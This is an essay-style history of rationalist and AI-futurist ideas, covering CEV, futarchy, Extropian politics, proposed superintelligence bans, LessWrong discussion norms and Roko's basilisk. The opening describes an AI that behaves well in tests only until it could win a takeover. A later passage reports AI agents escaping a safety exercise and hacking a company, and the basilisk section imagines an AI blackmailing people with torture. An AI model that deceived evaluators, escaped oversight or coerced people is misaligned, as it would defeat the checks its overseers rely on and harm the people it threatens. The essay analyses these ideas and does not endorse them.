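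Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied to Collier that the argument doesn't depend on speed. However slowly AI improves, there has to be a first time that AIs are able to take over, and every test before then will have taken place when they couldn't. An AI that behaves well because it would lose a fight may give the same answers in those tests as one that doesn't want to fight. How useful it is to practice on weaker systems therefore depends on how closely they resemble the ones that could win, and a slow takeoff would at least give researchers more time to study the resemblance.

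## Plans to settle moral and political questions by design

Even if engineers knew how to give a superintelligence any goal they liked, somebody would still have to choose the goal. Rationalists and AI futurists have tended to be wary of choosing it directly, preferring to design a procedure, such as a market or a calculation inside a machine, to find good answers whatever its designer believes. The earliest of these designs came from people who hoped to do without a government. Others are for governments and don't involve AI.

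### The Extropians and spontaneous order

Max More summed up Extropian beliefs in a list of principles, which he kept revising. The Lifeboat Foundation has a copy of version 2.01, dated 7 August 1992. A later version had five principles, whose initials spelled BEST DO IT SO. The first was Boundless Expansion, which *The Extropian Principles* explained as seeking an unlimited lifespan and removing political, cultural, biological and psychological limits. The last was Spontaneous Order, which the Christian Transhumanism wiki's *Principles of Extropy* defines as support for "decentralized, voluntaristic social coordination processes".

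The idea owes most to the economist Friedrich Hayek. Nobody plans how much bread a city will eat tomorrow, but bakers who watch their prices and sales get it roughly right. Extropians thought that nearly everything could work this way. Max More wanted the air to be privately owned to remedy pollution, and he told the *Ottawa Citizen* (1995) that new research on self-organising systems supported his economics.

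Extropians disagreed about how much government should remain. Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier, in *Cosmos-Politanism* (2024), a study of transhumanists' ideas about world order, found that some would have kept a minimal state to manage money and policing. Most wanted private companies to take over those jobs and national defence too, until only contracts between individuals remained. Tom Morrow proposed starting a free community called Extropia in international waters. Max More expected the Earth to remain "statist" and had higher hopes for space. He had a low opinion of political parties, including libertarian ones.

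A market can't do all of this on its own. Private police might enforce a contract for clean air, but before anyone can sell the air, somebody has to decide who owns it. Bostrom, who had been on the Extropians' mailing list, doubted that competition would preserve things like leisure and play, which are valuable but don't help anybody win.

More himself soon dropped Spontaneous Order from his list. In *Re: The Extropian Principles*, in September 1996, he told a correspondent that he was replacing it with Self-Ownership, which he said included Spontaneous Order, self-esteem and respect for others. Version 3.1 has neither principle, but it does have Self-Direction and an "Open Society", which the wiki's list describes as "information and democracy".

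### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky had decided by the end of 2002 that a superintelligence could pursue any goal, so he couldn't rely on a good one to emerge by itself. He also didn't trust programmers to write one. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) complained that everyone had four great moral principles to put into an AI and no one had asked what would happen if the principles were wrong. His alternative, CEV, was for the AI to work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and then do that.

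Yudkowsky explained the idea with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is box B, because he would ask for B if he knew where the diamond was. To find humanity's volition, the AI would model people's minds in as much detail as it needed and predict how they would change under four improvements.

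Fred would choose the right box if he "knew more". "Thought faster" also covers thinking better, since somebody with an elaborate plan for reaching a banana might see a simpler one after another week's thought. People would also be "more the people we wished we were". For example, Fred wants to kill Steve and says this is because Steve hurts others. If the AI finds that Fred simply hates Steve, and that Fred also believes hatred never justifies killing, then killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. People would also have "grown up farther together", so the AI would predict how they'd influence one another instead of imagining each of them alone.

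Yudkowsky used three terms for the ways extrapolating a person's wishes might become unreliable. "Spread" is unpredictability, as when a hypothetical man, Fred, has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred will complain whether or not he gets one. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to Fred as he is now.

Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI would weigh how strong and clear each wish is as well as how many people hold it. A strong, clear wish held by 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled one held by 60%. Yudkowsky also thought that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. For example, if there were an 80% chance that our distant future selves would love cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't fill our lives with cheesecake, but it might well stop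 people from destroying the cheesecakes we have. If human wishes proved too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should shut itself down safely.

CEV was meant only as a starting point. The AI would work out what procedure the extrapolated humans would prefer to CEV and could then replace itself with that, whether it was another AI, a constitution or nothing. Yudkowsky realised while writing the essay that he had been confusing this starting point with a description of a nice place to live, and he said in the text that the essay was already obsolete.

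The wishes that count are those of everyone now alive, about six billion people in 2004. Chimpanzees and future generations have no say, so their treatment depends on how much living people turn out to care about them. To argue for including everyone, Yudkowsky asks the reader to imagine that members of al-Qaeda are building a superintelligence and sincerely want to avoid a terrible mistake. Since they would never listen to an outsider who told them to abandon Islam, the outsider could instead advise them to distrust their present opinions and consult the rest of humanity. The outsider would give the same advice to an American atheist such as Yudkowsky, who decided to follow it.

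Some readers asked why the AI shouldn't just satisfy each person's volition individually. Yudkowsky replied that a collective procedure allows a vote to switch to an individual one, but individuals who each control only their own share can never vote to change the system. He also worried that an AI that faithfully extrapolated the mind of a six-month-old might produce something very strange, because nothing in that mind aims at becoming an adult human.

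### Objections to CEV, and Yudkowsky's own doubts

People might never agree, however much they learned. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong post, compares a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to settle a question about a mathematical game. It's hard to say what both would want after enough reflection, or whether either would still be recognisable. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky's later account on Arbital, answers that agreement needn't be complete. If nearly everyone wants to avoid extinction but people differ about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent extinction and leave the toppings alone. This is reasonable for minor differences, but most serious political disputes are about things that can't be left alone. Parents and children's-rights campaigners, for example, may both have strong and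 considered views about the same child.

Somebody also has to choose the procedure. Yudkowsky admitted that different starting definitions of volition might lead to different endings, each acceptable by its own standards. He was willing to accept this ("Okay. Whatever") provided that people ended up somewhere nice. Arbital has a better argument, which is that people who disagree about the answer can still agree on how to look for it, just as two physicists with different figures for the mass of an electron can both trust experiments. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an electron has a mass whatever the physicists think, whereas on Yudkowsky's theory of ethics two people who disagree about what is right may be asking different questions.

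He therefore adds a bargaining argument. Alice can't persuade Carol that the AI should follow only Alice's wishes, and Bob can't persuade her that it should follow only his, so they may as well include everybody. This works as long as Alice needs Carol's consent, but a company or government far enough ahead in AI might not need anyone else's consent.

In 2004, Yudkowsky worried most that only 20% of people would care about being kind after extrapolation. The other 80% might then vote to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, since the voters would lose nothing by it. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights, because he expected to get at least three of any ten rights wrong and thought that fixing the outcome in advance would amount to taking over the world. He was willing to consider a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at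 the predicted result and answer only yes or no. The programmers could have an off switch but no way to steer the outcome. If the result was unacceptable, they could try another design, up to about three times. After that, he thought, they would be choosing the future that suited them.

By the time of the Arbital account, Yudkowsky no longer thought that CEV was suitable for the first superintelligence. He considered it too complicated, and even "know more" is hard to define for a machine. He recommended first building an AI for a limited task, one large enough to get humanity out of immediate danger, and leaving CEV for a second AI.

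In 2023 Yudkowsky added a more serious doubt about coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which he credited to Thomas Cederborg. One way to settle conflicts would be to let representatives of different values negotiate, with a lottery to pick one of them as dictator if talks fail. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everybody else, and that this hell would be 100 times as bad as a heaven would be good. If heaven is worth 1 and nothing is worth 0, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01, to everyone else. They would be better off with nothing, so the 1% could demand the whole future in exchange for not doing harm. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the lottery. He wrote that anyone who could miss such a problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliable enough to implement CEV, and that ordinary humans probably shouldn't attempt it anyway.

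### Futarchy

Robin Hanson's proposal, which he named futarchy, does not require superintelligence. *Futarchy* proposes that voters decide questions of value and bettors decide questions of fact. Elected representatives would define how to measure national welfare, and officials would measure it afterwards. A proposal would become law whenever a betting market clearly estimated that it would raise expected welfare.

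Hanson thinks much of the difference between rich and poor nations comes from dumb policies that informed people had good reason to oppose at the time. He also thinks it isn't very hard to tell afterwards whether a nation is rich and satisfied or poor and miserable. GDP might be a good enough measure, and representatives could add health, leisure, inequality or the environment to it. Finally, he argues that betting markets are unusually good at collecting what people know, because those who don't know much either keep quiet or lose their money. For instance, orange juice futures have improved on government weather forecasts, and markets consistently beat Hewlett-Packard's official forecasts of its printer sales.

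Suppose a parliament defines welfare as an index from 0 to 100, which statisticians will calculate in ten years, and a member proposes a land tax. Traders can buy two contracts that each pay $1 per point on the index, but the first counts only if the tax passes and the second only if it fails. The first trades at $62 and the second at $58, which means traders expect welfare to be four points higher with the tax. The tax therefore becomes law, and everyone who traded the second contract gets their money back. If the index stands at 65 ten years later, anyone who bought the first contract at $62 makes $3, and the seller loses $3.

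A trader who expected the tax to leave the index at 55 could have sold the first contract at $62 in the hope of making $7, and her selling would have lowered the price. The chance of profit gives people who think the market is wrong a reason to correct it. But nobody will learn whether $58 was a good estimate, because the tax passed.

The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight makes a more basic objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025). A price of $62 is an estimate of welfare if the tax passes, but the reasons it passes may themselves affect welfare. In Dynomight's example, the chair of Tesla's board is deciding whether to fire Elon Musk. Traders think a new chief executive would be slightly better, but have also heard that the chair may hate Musk enough to wreck the company. Firing him would be evidence that the rumour is true, so they expect a low share price if she fires him, even though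 the firing itself would do good.

The same thing could happen to the land tax. Suppose the tax always lowers welfare by two points, and good and bad times are equally likely. Suppose also that ministers make the final decision, know which times are coming, and pass new taxes only in good times.

| | Without the tax | With the tax |
|---|---|---|
| Good times | 64 | 62 |
| Bad times | 58 | 56 |

The tax passes only in good times, so traders correctly price the first contract at $62. It fails only in bad times, so they correctly price the second at $58. These are the same prices as before, and they make a harmful tax look four points better than no tax.

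In a proper futarchy the market would decide instead of the ministers, but Dynomight argues that it could still choose badly. In his example, traders buy contracts on two coins, and the coin with the higher-priced contract is tossed. Holders of its contract receive $1 if it lands heads, and trades on the other coin are refunded. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance that it always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Coin A is the better choice, but a trader who expects others to discover the truth about coin B will pay more for B. If B always lands heads, its price rises and he wins. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, A is tossed instead, and he gets his money back. When Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders, they bid B far above A before he revealed the truth about B, a day before the market closed.

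Hanson accepts the arithmetic, and he had listed "decision selection bias" as a potential problem in the slides for his 2002 talk *Conditional Markets*. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he replies that the bias appears only when new information arrives after the market sets a price and before anyone acts on it. Governments can avoid that by announcing exactly when they'll decide and by letting insiders trade. If the right time to decide is uncertain, the market can price waiting as a third option. The prices in Bailey's market were right at its close, when everyone knew about the coin.

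In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson also suggests that a futarchy should randomly reject about 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. These rejections would show what happens without a policy when it would normally have passed. A reader asked whether traders would need to bet on the random rejections separately, and the land tax example suggests that they would. If 5% of the taxes that ministers meant to pass were rejected at random, the price of the second contract would rise only from $58 to about $58.29, because nearly all rejections would still happen in bad times. A separate contract for random rejections would trade at $64, which would show that the tax is harmful.

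Hanson and Dynomight mostly agree about the mathematics but disagree about how often a real government could meet the conditions. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that Hanson's remedies are not enough, because trading can produce the bias without any outside source of information. Hanson has said that theory has limits and that he hopes to run laboratory experiments. Until someone runs them, it seems sensible to follow Dynomight's recommendation and treat conditional prices as one more piece of statistical evidence.

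### A world government, an archipelago and two kinds of acceleration

Unlike the Extropians, Bostrom thought that competition between states was itself a danger, since a world with nobody in charge can't reliably stop one of its members from building something that kills everyone. He used the word "singleton" for a single decision-making body at the highest level. Bell and Taillandier explain that it could be a world state or a superintelligence, and that Bostrom hoped its makers would design it to serve everyone with a say in its construction. He was more cautious about the near future, favouring treaties, better use of experts and no sudden changes in who holds wealth and power.

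Scott Alexander's Archipelago, which he described on Slate Star Codex in 2014, would let people who disagree live apart. Anyone could found a community with any rules, and anyone could leave. A central government would prevent wars, deal with pollution and other harms that cross borders, and make sure that children knew they had other places to go. The government would therefore have to decide what counts as a harm and what parents may teach, which are among the questions people would have separated to avoid arguing about.

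The "long reflection" would put off the argument instead. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that once humanity is safe from extinction, it should take as long as it needs to work out what kind of future is best before doing anything irreversible. Hanson objected that making everyone wait would require a government strong enough to stop anybody from going ahead, and that such a government might never end the wait.

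Effective accelerationists, whose movement started online in 2022, see no reason to wait. Their best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, wrote as Beff Jezos. He argued that the laws of thermodynamics favour forms of life and civilisation that capture more energy, and that civilisations learn to do this through free markets, so governments should leave AI alone. This is the Extropians' idea of spontaneous order, supported with an argument from physics. But a natural process can still go badly for the people in it, as Yudkowsky had realised about intelligence in 2002.

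In 2023 Vitalik Buterin proposed a compromise called d/acc, where the "d" stands for defensive, decentralised or democratic. He agreed with the accelerationists that technology has mostly been good, but thought that people should speed up the kinds that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. Where defence is easier, nobody needs a world government to keep them safe. But some technologies can be used for both attack and defence, and a superintelligence might overwhelm any defence. In 2025 Buterin accepted that stronger measures might be needed, including a way to shut down most of the world's large-scale computing for a year or two.

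### Do the designs avoid politics?

Bell and Taillandier trace transhumanism from British socialists of the 1920s to More and Bostrom. They find that nearly all the transhumanists they studied expected more from changing human nature than from changing institutions, and cared more about the species than about any nation. Nearly all also gave scientists, entrepreneurs or computers the leading role in deciding where humanity should go. Bell and Taillandier conclude that most ultimately wanted a world in which "politics as we know it would no longer exist", because technology would remove the causes of conflict by ending scarcity or merging people's minds.

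Alexander Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, is more hostile. He borrows the term "up wing" from the futurist F. M. Esfandiary, who claimed in 1973 that left and right were both too resigned to the human condition. Thomas argues that up-wingers treat technology as a way out of every moral and political dispute, which lets them ignore questions about power. He says he belongs to the other side, which stresses human limits and dependence on the environment.

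The charge fits More well, because he described extropianism as a politics of individual behaviour and hoped to leave governments behind. It fits Hanson badly, because futarchy keeps elections and the winners still have to argue over the important question of what to include in the index. If the parliament's index were the average of an income score and an equality score, the land tax could raise income from 60 to 72 and lower equality from 56 to 52, which would raise the index from 58 to 62, as in the earlier example. If the parliament counted equality four times as heavily as income, the tax would lower the index from 56.8 to 56 and would fail. Every party would know this and would fight over the weights. The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. Others accuse futarchy of treating markets as a cure for everything and people as calculating machines.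 Hanson replies in *Response to Suri Re Futarchy* that it doesn't depend on any such view of people.

CEV is harder to judge. Yudkowsky knew he was making a political choice, writing that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He denied in *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) that the builders of a Friendly AI would impose their own values on it. But he barred members of the SL4 mailing list from debating what CEV would decide unless they donated to the Singularity Institute. A $10 donation allowed them to debate it for 48 hours, and $1,000 allowed them to do so until the Singularity.

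A bigger problem arises after the AI starts. Yudkowsky thought it would be silly to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, and he guessed that people would be worse off if the AI showed them its reasoning. He expected them to vote directly once they were wise enough, but the AI would judge when that was. In an ordinary democracy, people who lose a vote can demand reasons, organise and try again. CEV replaces all of that with a prediction of what they would eventually think, and they have no way to show that the prediction is wrong. Thomas and Bell and Taillandier are right about this much, even though Yudkowsky meant CEV to protect people from programmers like himself.

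### Asking governments for a ban

In 1999, Yudkowsky planned to move his project abroad if American law got in the way. He now wants legal restrictions that apply to everyone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares call for an international treaty and suggest that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without inspectors watching.

MIRI researchers published a draft agreement that November. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans the largest training runs, moves AI chips into monitored buildings and restricts some research. The limit on training is 10^24 operations, around a twentieth of what outsiders estimate OpenAI used for GPT-4, released in 2023.

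The draft would let each side check that the other has stopped, which is meant to answer Vinge's objection that a ban only lets another country get there first. Governments would still have to negotiate who inspects whom, what to do about countries that refuse to sign, and when, if ever, to lift the ban, because no mechanism decides these things for them.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. According to Sanders's office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*), the bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator has set safety rules, and require the government to seek international agreements to the same end. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that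 Sanders mentioned a recent incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face. It was unclear how much support the bill would get.

The bill asks for much of what Yudkowsky and Soares had asked for a year earlier, but a series of public statements is a better-documented influence than their book. Sanders had introduced an earlier bill in March 2026, the U.S. Senate's *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026). According to an EA Forum post, it begins by citing warnings from AI executives and from the researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and a 2025 statement on superintelligence. The letter and the statement both came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Jaan Tallinn helped to found. Rationalists and their donors clearly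 helped to bring the subject to politicians' attention, but this doesn't show that the book led to the Act.

Sanders also has his own reasons. His announcement attacks "AI oligarchs", and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, is his ally against data centres. Both men can dislike the companies trying to cause an intelligence explosion without believing in one.

Superintelligence is hard to define in law, as the Act's definition shows. The summary by Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Bostrom and Yudkowsky would recognise the second description, but the first could apply to AI that millions of people already use.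 A narrower law might forbid only the use of AI to design better AI, which is how Good expected an intelligence explosion to start. Its drafters would then have to decide how much help human researchers could still get from existing AI.

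## Rules for discussion and conduct

Rationalists have run a website since 2009 and have written many rules for it. Most of the rules are meant to help two people who disagree find out which of them is wrong.

Early in 2023, two members published rival lists of norms. Duncan Sabien, who had taught at CFAR, wrote *Basics of Rationalist Discourse* by picking about a dozen people he thought argued unusually well and writing down what they did differently. Rob Bensinger of MIRI liked the result but had other ideas about what was basic, so he wrote *Elements of Rationalist Discourse*. Neither list is official, but LessWrong's moderators link to both in their guide for new users as "suggestive of the culture around here".

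### How members are supposed to argue

The guide explains that members would say something has a 1% chance or less where other people would call it extremely unlikely. Sabien gives a good reason for this. A group once agreed that there was "a very real chance" of some outcome, and only later discovered that one member had meant 20% and another 80%.

With numbers, people can also calculate how much new evidence should change their beliefs. Suppose a member thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that an AI saw the answers to a test during training. The AI then gives a wrong answer that matches a misprint in the answer key, which is nine times as likely if it saw the answers as if it didn't. Multiplying the odds by nine gives 9 to 4, or a probability of about 69%. The result is only as good as the numbers used, and in one of Sabien's model sentences the speaker admits to "sort of making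 up numbers".

Betting is a check on made-up probabilities. Someone who offers five to one that a shop stocks a product risks $5 to win $1, so they should be more than 83% sure. If Alice gives an event an 80% chance and Bob gives it 40%, Alice can pay Bob 60 cents for his promise to pay her $1 if it happens, and each of them expects to gain 20 cents.

Betting on human extinction is harder, because the winner couldn't collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan got around this by paying Yudkowsky $100 up front. Yudkowsky will owe him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't destroyed the world by 2030. But the bet is also a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which someone short of cash might accept without expecting the world to end.

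Many essays begin with a note on their "epistemic status", in which the author explains how far to trust what follows. In a typical note, the author might say that they wrote the essay in an afternoon, know the history well, are 60% confident in the explanation and haven't checked the statistics. Scott Alexander's blog helped to make these notes popular. They are useful to people who read the essay itself, but people who repeat its claims tend to omit the note.

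Members also try to answer the best case for the other side rather than a straw man, which they call "steelmanning". The improved argument may no longer be the opponent's. A supporter of nuclear power might decide that the best objection is the cost of the plants, and answer it thoroughly, while her opponent is worried about the waste. Bensinger recommends a stricter test, paraphrasing people's views back to them to see whether they recognise them. Caplan had named this the Ideological Turing Test.

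CFAR taught a more elaborate method called double crux. A crux is a belief that would change your mind about the main question if it proved false, and a double crux is one that both people share. In *Double Crux*, Alice wants to spend more on space exploration, Bob calls it a decadent waste, and the discussion stalls. But if Alice mainly wants a Mars colony to outlive a catastrophe on Earth, and Bob mainly objects because the colony would die without supplies from Earth, they can stop arguing about decadence and look into whether a colony could feed itself.

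CFAR's instructors were still experimenting with double crux when CFAR explained it in 2016, and they described their write-up as more of a folk recipe. Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, objected in *Contra double crux* (2017) that most considered opinions depend on many reasons, none of which is decisive alone. This seems right for most political questions. Finding a crux also may not help much if nobody can test it. For example, Hanson and Yudkowsky traced their 2008 dispute to whether intelligence is mostly architecture, but they still disagreed.

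A person who declares Crocker's rules gives others permission to "optimize their messages for information, not for being nice", and accepts the blame for being offended by those messages. In *I declare Crocker's Rules today*, Ben Kuhn adopted the rules only for a feedback form on his website, and only for a few days. His readers could call him a moron, but he gained no right to insult them, because the rules cover only what others may say to the person who declares them.

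The norm against using examples from party politics comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Politics is the Mind-Killer* (2007). He objected to an AI textbook that illustrated a problem in logic by asking whether Richard Nixon, a Quaker and a Republican, was a pacifist. He argued that the example would annoy Republican readers and distract everyone from a problem that had nothing to do with Nixon. He suggested that writers who need a political example use Louis XVI. He did not ask people to give up politics, which members who want governments to ban superintelligence can hardly avoid.

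### Votes and moderators

LessWrong helps enforce these norms through "karma", the points users receive when others vote for what they write. Users with more karma have stronger votes. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, an ordinary vote is worth one or two points, but users can also hold the button down to cast a strong vote. A strong vote is worth 1 point from a newcomer, 6 from a user with 1,000 karma, 9 from one with 10,000 and 16 from one with at least 500,000, so a user with 10,000 karma can cancel the ordinary votes of nine newcomers.

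Defenders of the system say that on most websites, whoever turns up when a thread becomes popular decides the score. The danger is that a few long-time members decide it instead. The EA Forum has a similar system. In *revisiting the karma system*, one user complained that he could already cast strong votes worth five points after writing fewer than a dozen full posts. He thought this encouraged groupthink.

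Since 2022, each comment on LessWrong has had two scores, one for whether readers want to see more comments like it and one for whether they agree with it. A careful argument that AI is harmless might get 30 on the first and −20 on the second, and only the first affects its author's karma. Duncan Sabien wanted buttons for true and false instead, and said that a large negative agreement score would feel like being told he didn't belong.

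LessWrong's moderators review everyone's first post or comment before it appears, and they have particularly high standards for newcomers who write about AI. They put what they reject on a public page, without the author's name, so that others can check their decisions. The site also publishes a log of deleted comments and bans. In *pro tips for commenting on LessWrong*, the moderator Raymond Arnold describes automatic limits on how often users can write. Users with less than 5 karma can write up to three comments a day and two posts a week. If their karma falls to −1, they can write only one comment a day and one post every two weeks.

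Some users complained that a few hostile voters could silence somebody, and the moderators later applied the harshest limits only to people with negative total karma. Arnold doubts that members get punished for dissent as such; for a long time the most popular post on the site was a critique of Yudkowsky's institute. Arnold thinks people who complain about downvotes have usually argued badly or repeated an old point. But he also thinks a mediocre comment tends to gain votes if it agrees with the consensus and lose them if it doesn't, so by his account dissenters have to write better than people who agree.

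The newest rules concern text written by AI. LessWrong doesn't allow first-time writers to submit any. In March 2026 it told established users to use a labelled block for any text that a language model had written or substantially edited, and it extended automatic rejection to their posts. The moderators argue that writing is a kind of testimony. They think a reader who finds a confident claim in an essay should be able to ask the author the reason for that confidence, and that it's no use if the author replies that a machine wrote the sentence. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, objected that he dictates his drafts and has an AI tidy them up. The moderators said this was fine if the editing was light, but they didn't trust most people, including many respected users, to judge whether it was.

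Moderators have found it much harder to deal with an established member who follows the rules in an unwelcome way. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, announced a three-year ban on Achmiz, one of the site's best-known critics. Habryka had spent around a hundred hours a year on him in almost all of the previous seven years. He complained that Achmiz asked short questions that implied an author had done something wrong, dismissed the long answers, and denied having implied anything. Habryka guessed that a critical comment takes about a fifth as long to write as a good reply. Few people read far enough into these exchanges to vote, so a handful of users with strong votes could make it look as if the whole site disagreed with the author.

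Habryka admitted that Achmiz also helped keep the site from becoming like LinkedIn, where nobody says anything bad about anybody. *Comment on "Banning Said Achmiz"* (2026) goes further, arguing that the ban contradicts LessWrong's stated values and that an idea its author can't explain to Achmiz is probably one he doesn't understand. Achmiz himself said that he understood the moderators perfectly well and disagreed with them.

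The published norms don't settle how many times one member may ask another for clarification. Sabien, who wrote the guidelines, tells members to treat a polite request for clarification as a friendly act, but Habryka objects that one person can make such requests without limit. Sabien also quarrelled with Achmiz, and the moderators temporarily banned both of them, according to *moderation notes re recent said duncan threads*.

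### Openness to offensive ideas

Bensinger's list includes a rule that people should answer an argument with a counter-argument, never by using violence, making threats or exposing someone's identity. Many members go further and think it is wrong to refuse to discuss an idea because it is offensive, and that norm has caused the community more trouble than any other.

Much of the controversy is about race and IQ. Some writers whom rationalists read and invite to events believe that genes explain part of the gap in average test scores between racial groups. Critics answer that the evidence doesn't support this, and that it wouldn't follow even if genes explained much of the variation in scores within each group. If a farmer sows the same mixed seed in good soil and poor soil, genes may explain all the differences in plant height within each field, but the soil explains the difference in average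 height between the fields.

In January 2023 Nick Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in the 1990s, in which he said that black people were less intelligent than white people and used a racial slur. He called the email disgusting. Critics noticed that he still declined to say whether genes contribute to differences in intelligence between racial groups, on the grounds that it wasn't his field.

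Neoreaction is a movement that rejects democracy and favors something like a monarchy or a state run as a company. Its best-known writer, Curtis Yarvin, had posted comments on the blog Overcoming Bias in its early days. In 2013 Scott Alexander wrote a long summary of neoreactionary ideas, as persuasively as he could, and later that year he wrote an even longer rebuttal. The summary followed the norm of steelmanning, but a persuasive summary can also win converts who never read the rebuttal. Yudkowsky rejected the movement outright, and under 1% of respondents to LessWrong's 2016 survey said they belonged to it.

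In June 2020 Alexander learned that Cade Metz, a reporter preparing a *New York Times* article on Slate Star Codex, meant to print his full name. Alexander took the blog down, saying that publicity would harm his work with psychiatric patients and that he had received death threats. Thousands of people signed a petition to the paper. Many members saw Metz's plan as a clear breach of the rule against exposing somebody's identity, although Metz wasn't punishing Alexander for an argument, and Alexander's name was already fairly easy to find.

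Alexander gave his real name, Scott Siskind, when he opened Astral Codex Ten in January 2021, and the article appeared three weeks later. It presented the blog as a place where influential people in Silicon Valley could encounter dangerous ideas, and said that he had aligned himself with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, a book that linked race and IQ. Alexander replied that he had agreed with Murray about poverty. The post in question compared their views on whether poor workers could retrain and whether they should get a basic income, and didn't discuss race, so the article's wording was misleading. But the suspicion it raised about his views wasn't baseless. A former friend, Topher Brennan, then published emails that he said Alexander had sent him in 2014. Their writer thought that claims about racial differences were probably partly correct, and that neoreactionaries had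 a few useful insights among a lot of rubbish.

The argument continued in June 2024 over Manifest, a conference about prediction markets held at Lighthaven. *The Guardian* reported that the speakers included several people with links to eugenics or scientific racism. One was Richard Hanania, who had written for white supremacist websites under a pseudonym in his twenties and has since renounced those views. An attendee complained on the EA Forum about the number of such guests. The organisers defended themselves by saying that they had invited people with interesting things to say and didn't endorse all of it. Hanania, for instance, had helped to run a forecasting tournament.

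Members who defend this openness argue that suppressing a bad idea makes it look like a forbidden truth, and that people who can discuss only respectable ideas would have missed the danger from AI when it sounded absurd. Critics reply that the burden falls on particular people. A black forecaster at Manifest may have to spend the weekend among guests debating whether he is likely to be stupid. If he stays away, the organisers will hear less criticism the next year and may conclude that nobody minds.

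The critics have the better case about conferences. A rule against answering arguments with threats doesn't oblige organisers to offer anyone a speaking slot, and slots are limited. Even some members find Bensinger's rule too simple. One reviewer of his list argued that when a group keeps producing dishonest arguments, it can be right to take away its power without refuting each one. LessWrong's moderators have limits too. They banned Achmiz for the way he argued, which they evidently considered more dangerous to the site than most offensive conclusions.

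### Information hazards and Roko's basilisk

Bostrom used the term "information hazards" for ideas that seem dangerous because they are true, such as the recipe for a deadly virus. In 2018 MIRI decided to keep most of its new research secret by default, in case it helped somebody build a powerful AI sooner. Few rationalists would object to keeping either kind of information secret. However, the most famous idea they suppressed, Roko's basilisk, was neither true nor useful.

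On 23 July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that a benevolent superintelligence might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't done all they could to help create it, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of them. Roko reasoned that such an AI could prevent an enormous amount of suffering, so many people would die for each day it was delayed, and it would want people in the past to have worked harder on building it. People who foresaw the punishment would help in order to avoid it. Those who had never heard of the idea would be safe, because the threat couldn't have influenced them. By this logic, reading the post put readers at risk. The name "Roko's basilisk" comes from a mythical creature that kills anyone who looks it in the eye.

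Roko used Yudkowsky's work on decision theory to explain how a future machine could influence people who live before it exists. That work starts from a puzzle called Newcomb's problem, in which a very reliable predictor lets you take either a sealed box alone or both the sealed box and a clear one containing £1,000. The predictor has already put £1,000,000 in the sealed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. If its predictions are 99% accurate, people who take only the sealed box receive £990,000 on average, and those who take both receive £11,000. Yudkowsky concluded that you should take only the sealed box, because your decision and the prediction both depend on the same way of thinking, even though the contents are already fixed. Roko argued that a person who predicts an AI's decisions could be in a similar relationship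 with it, which the AI could use for blackmail.

He meant this as a reason to be wary of building such an AI. He also proposed an escape, which gave the post its title, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick". The trick was to gamble on a quantum event. If every possible outcome happens in some branch of the universe, a version of the gambler would be rich enough to pay for a good AI.

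Most members who know the argument reject it. Once the AI exists, torturing people can't make it exist any earlier, so the torture would be pointless cruelty. Roko answered that the AI might be the kind that keeps to such policies, but then people would have to be able to predict its policy in detail. The predictor in Newcomb's problem knows the player extremely well, whereas nobody today can work out what a particular machine that hasn't been designed would decide. Yudkowsky made both of these points. Another reply is that people who never give in to blackmail give a blackmailer no reason to threaten them, and the AI would know this.

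A reader's fear of even a tiny chance of endless torture is a weak reason to help build the basilisk. There could just as well be an AI that punishes people for helping to build it, and there is no good reason to think either AI much more likely than the other. Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God in case he exists, has the same weakness.

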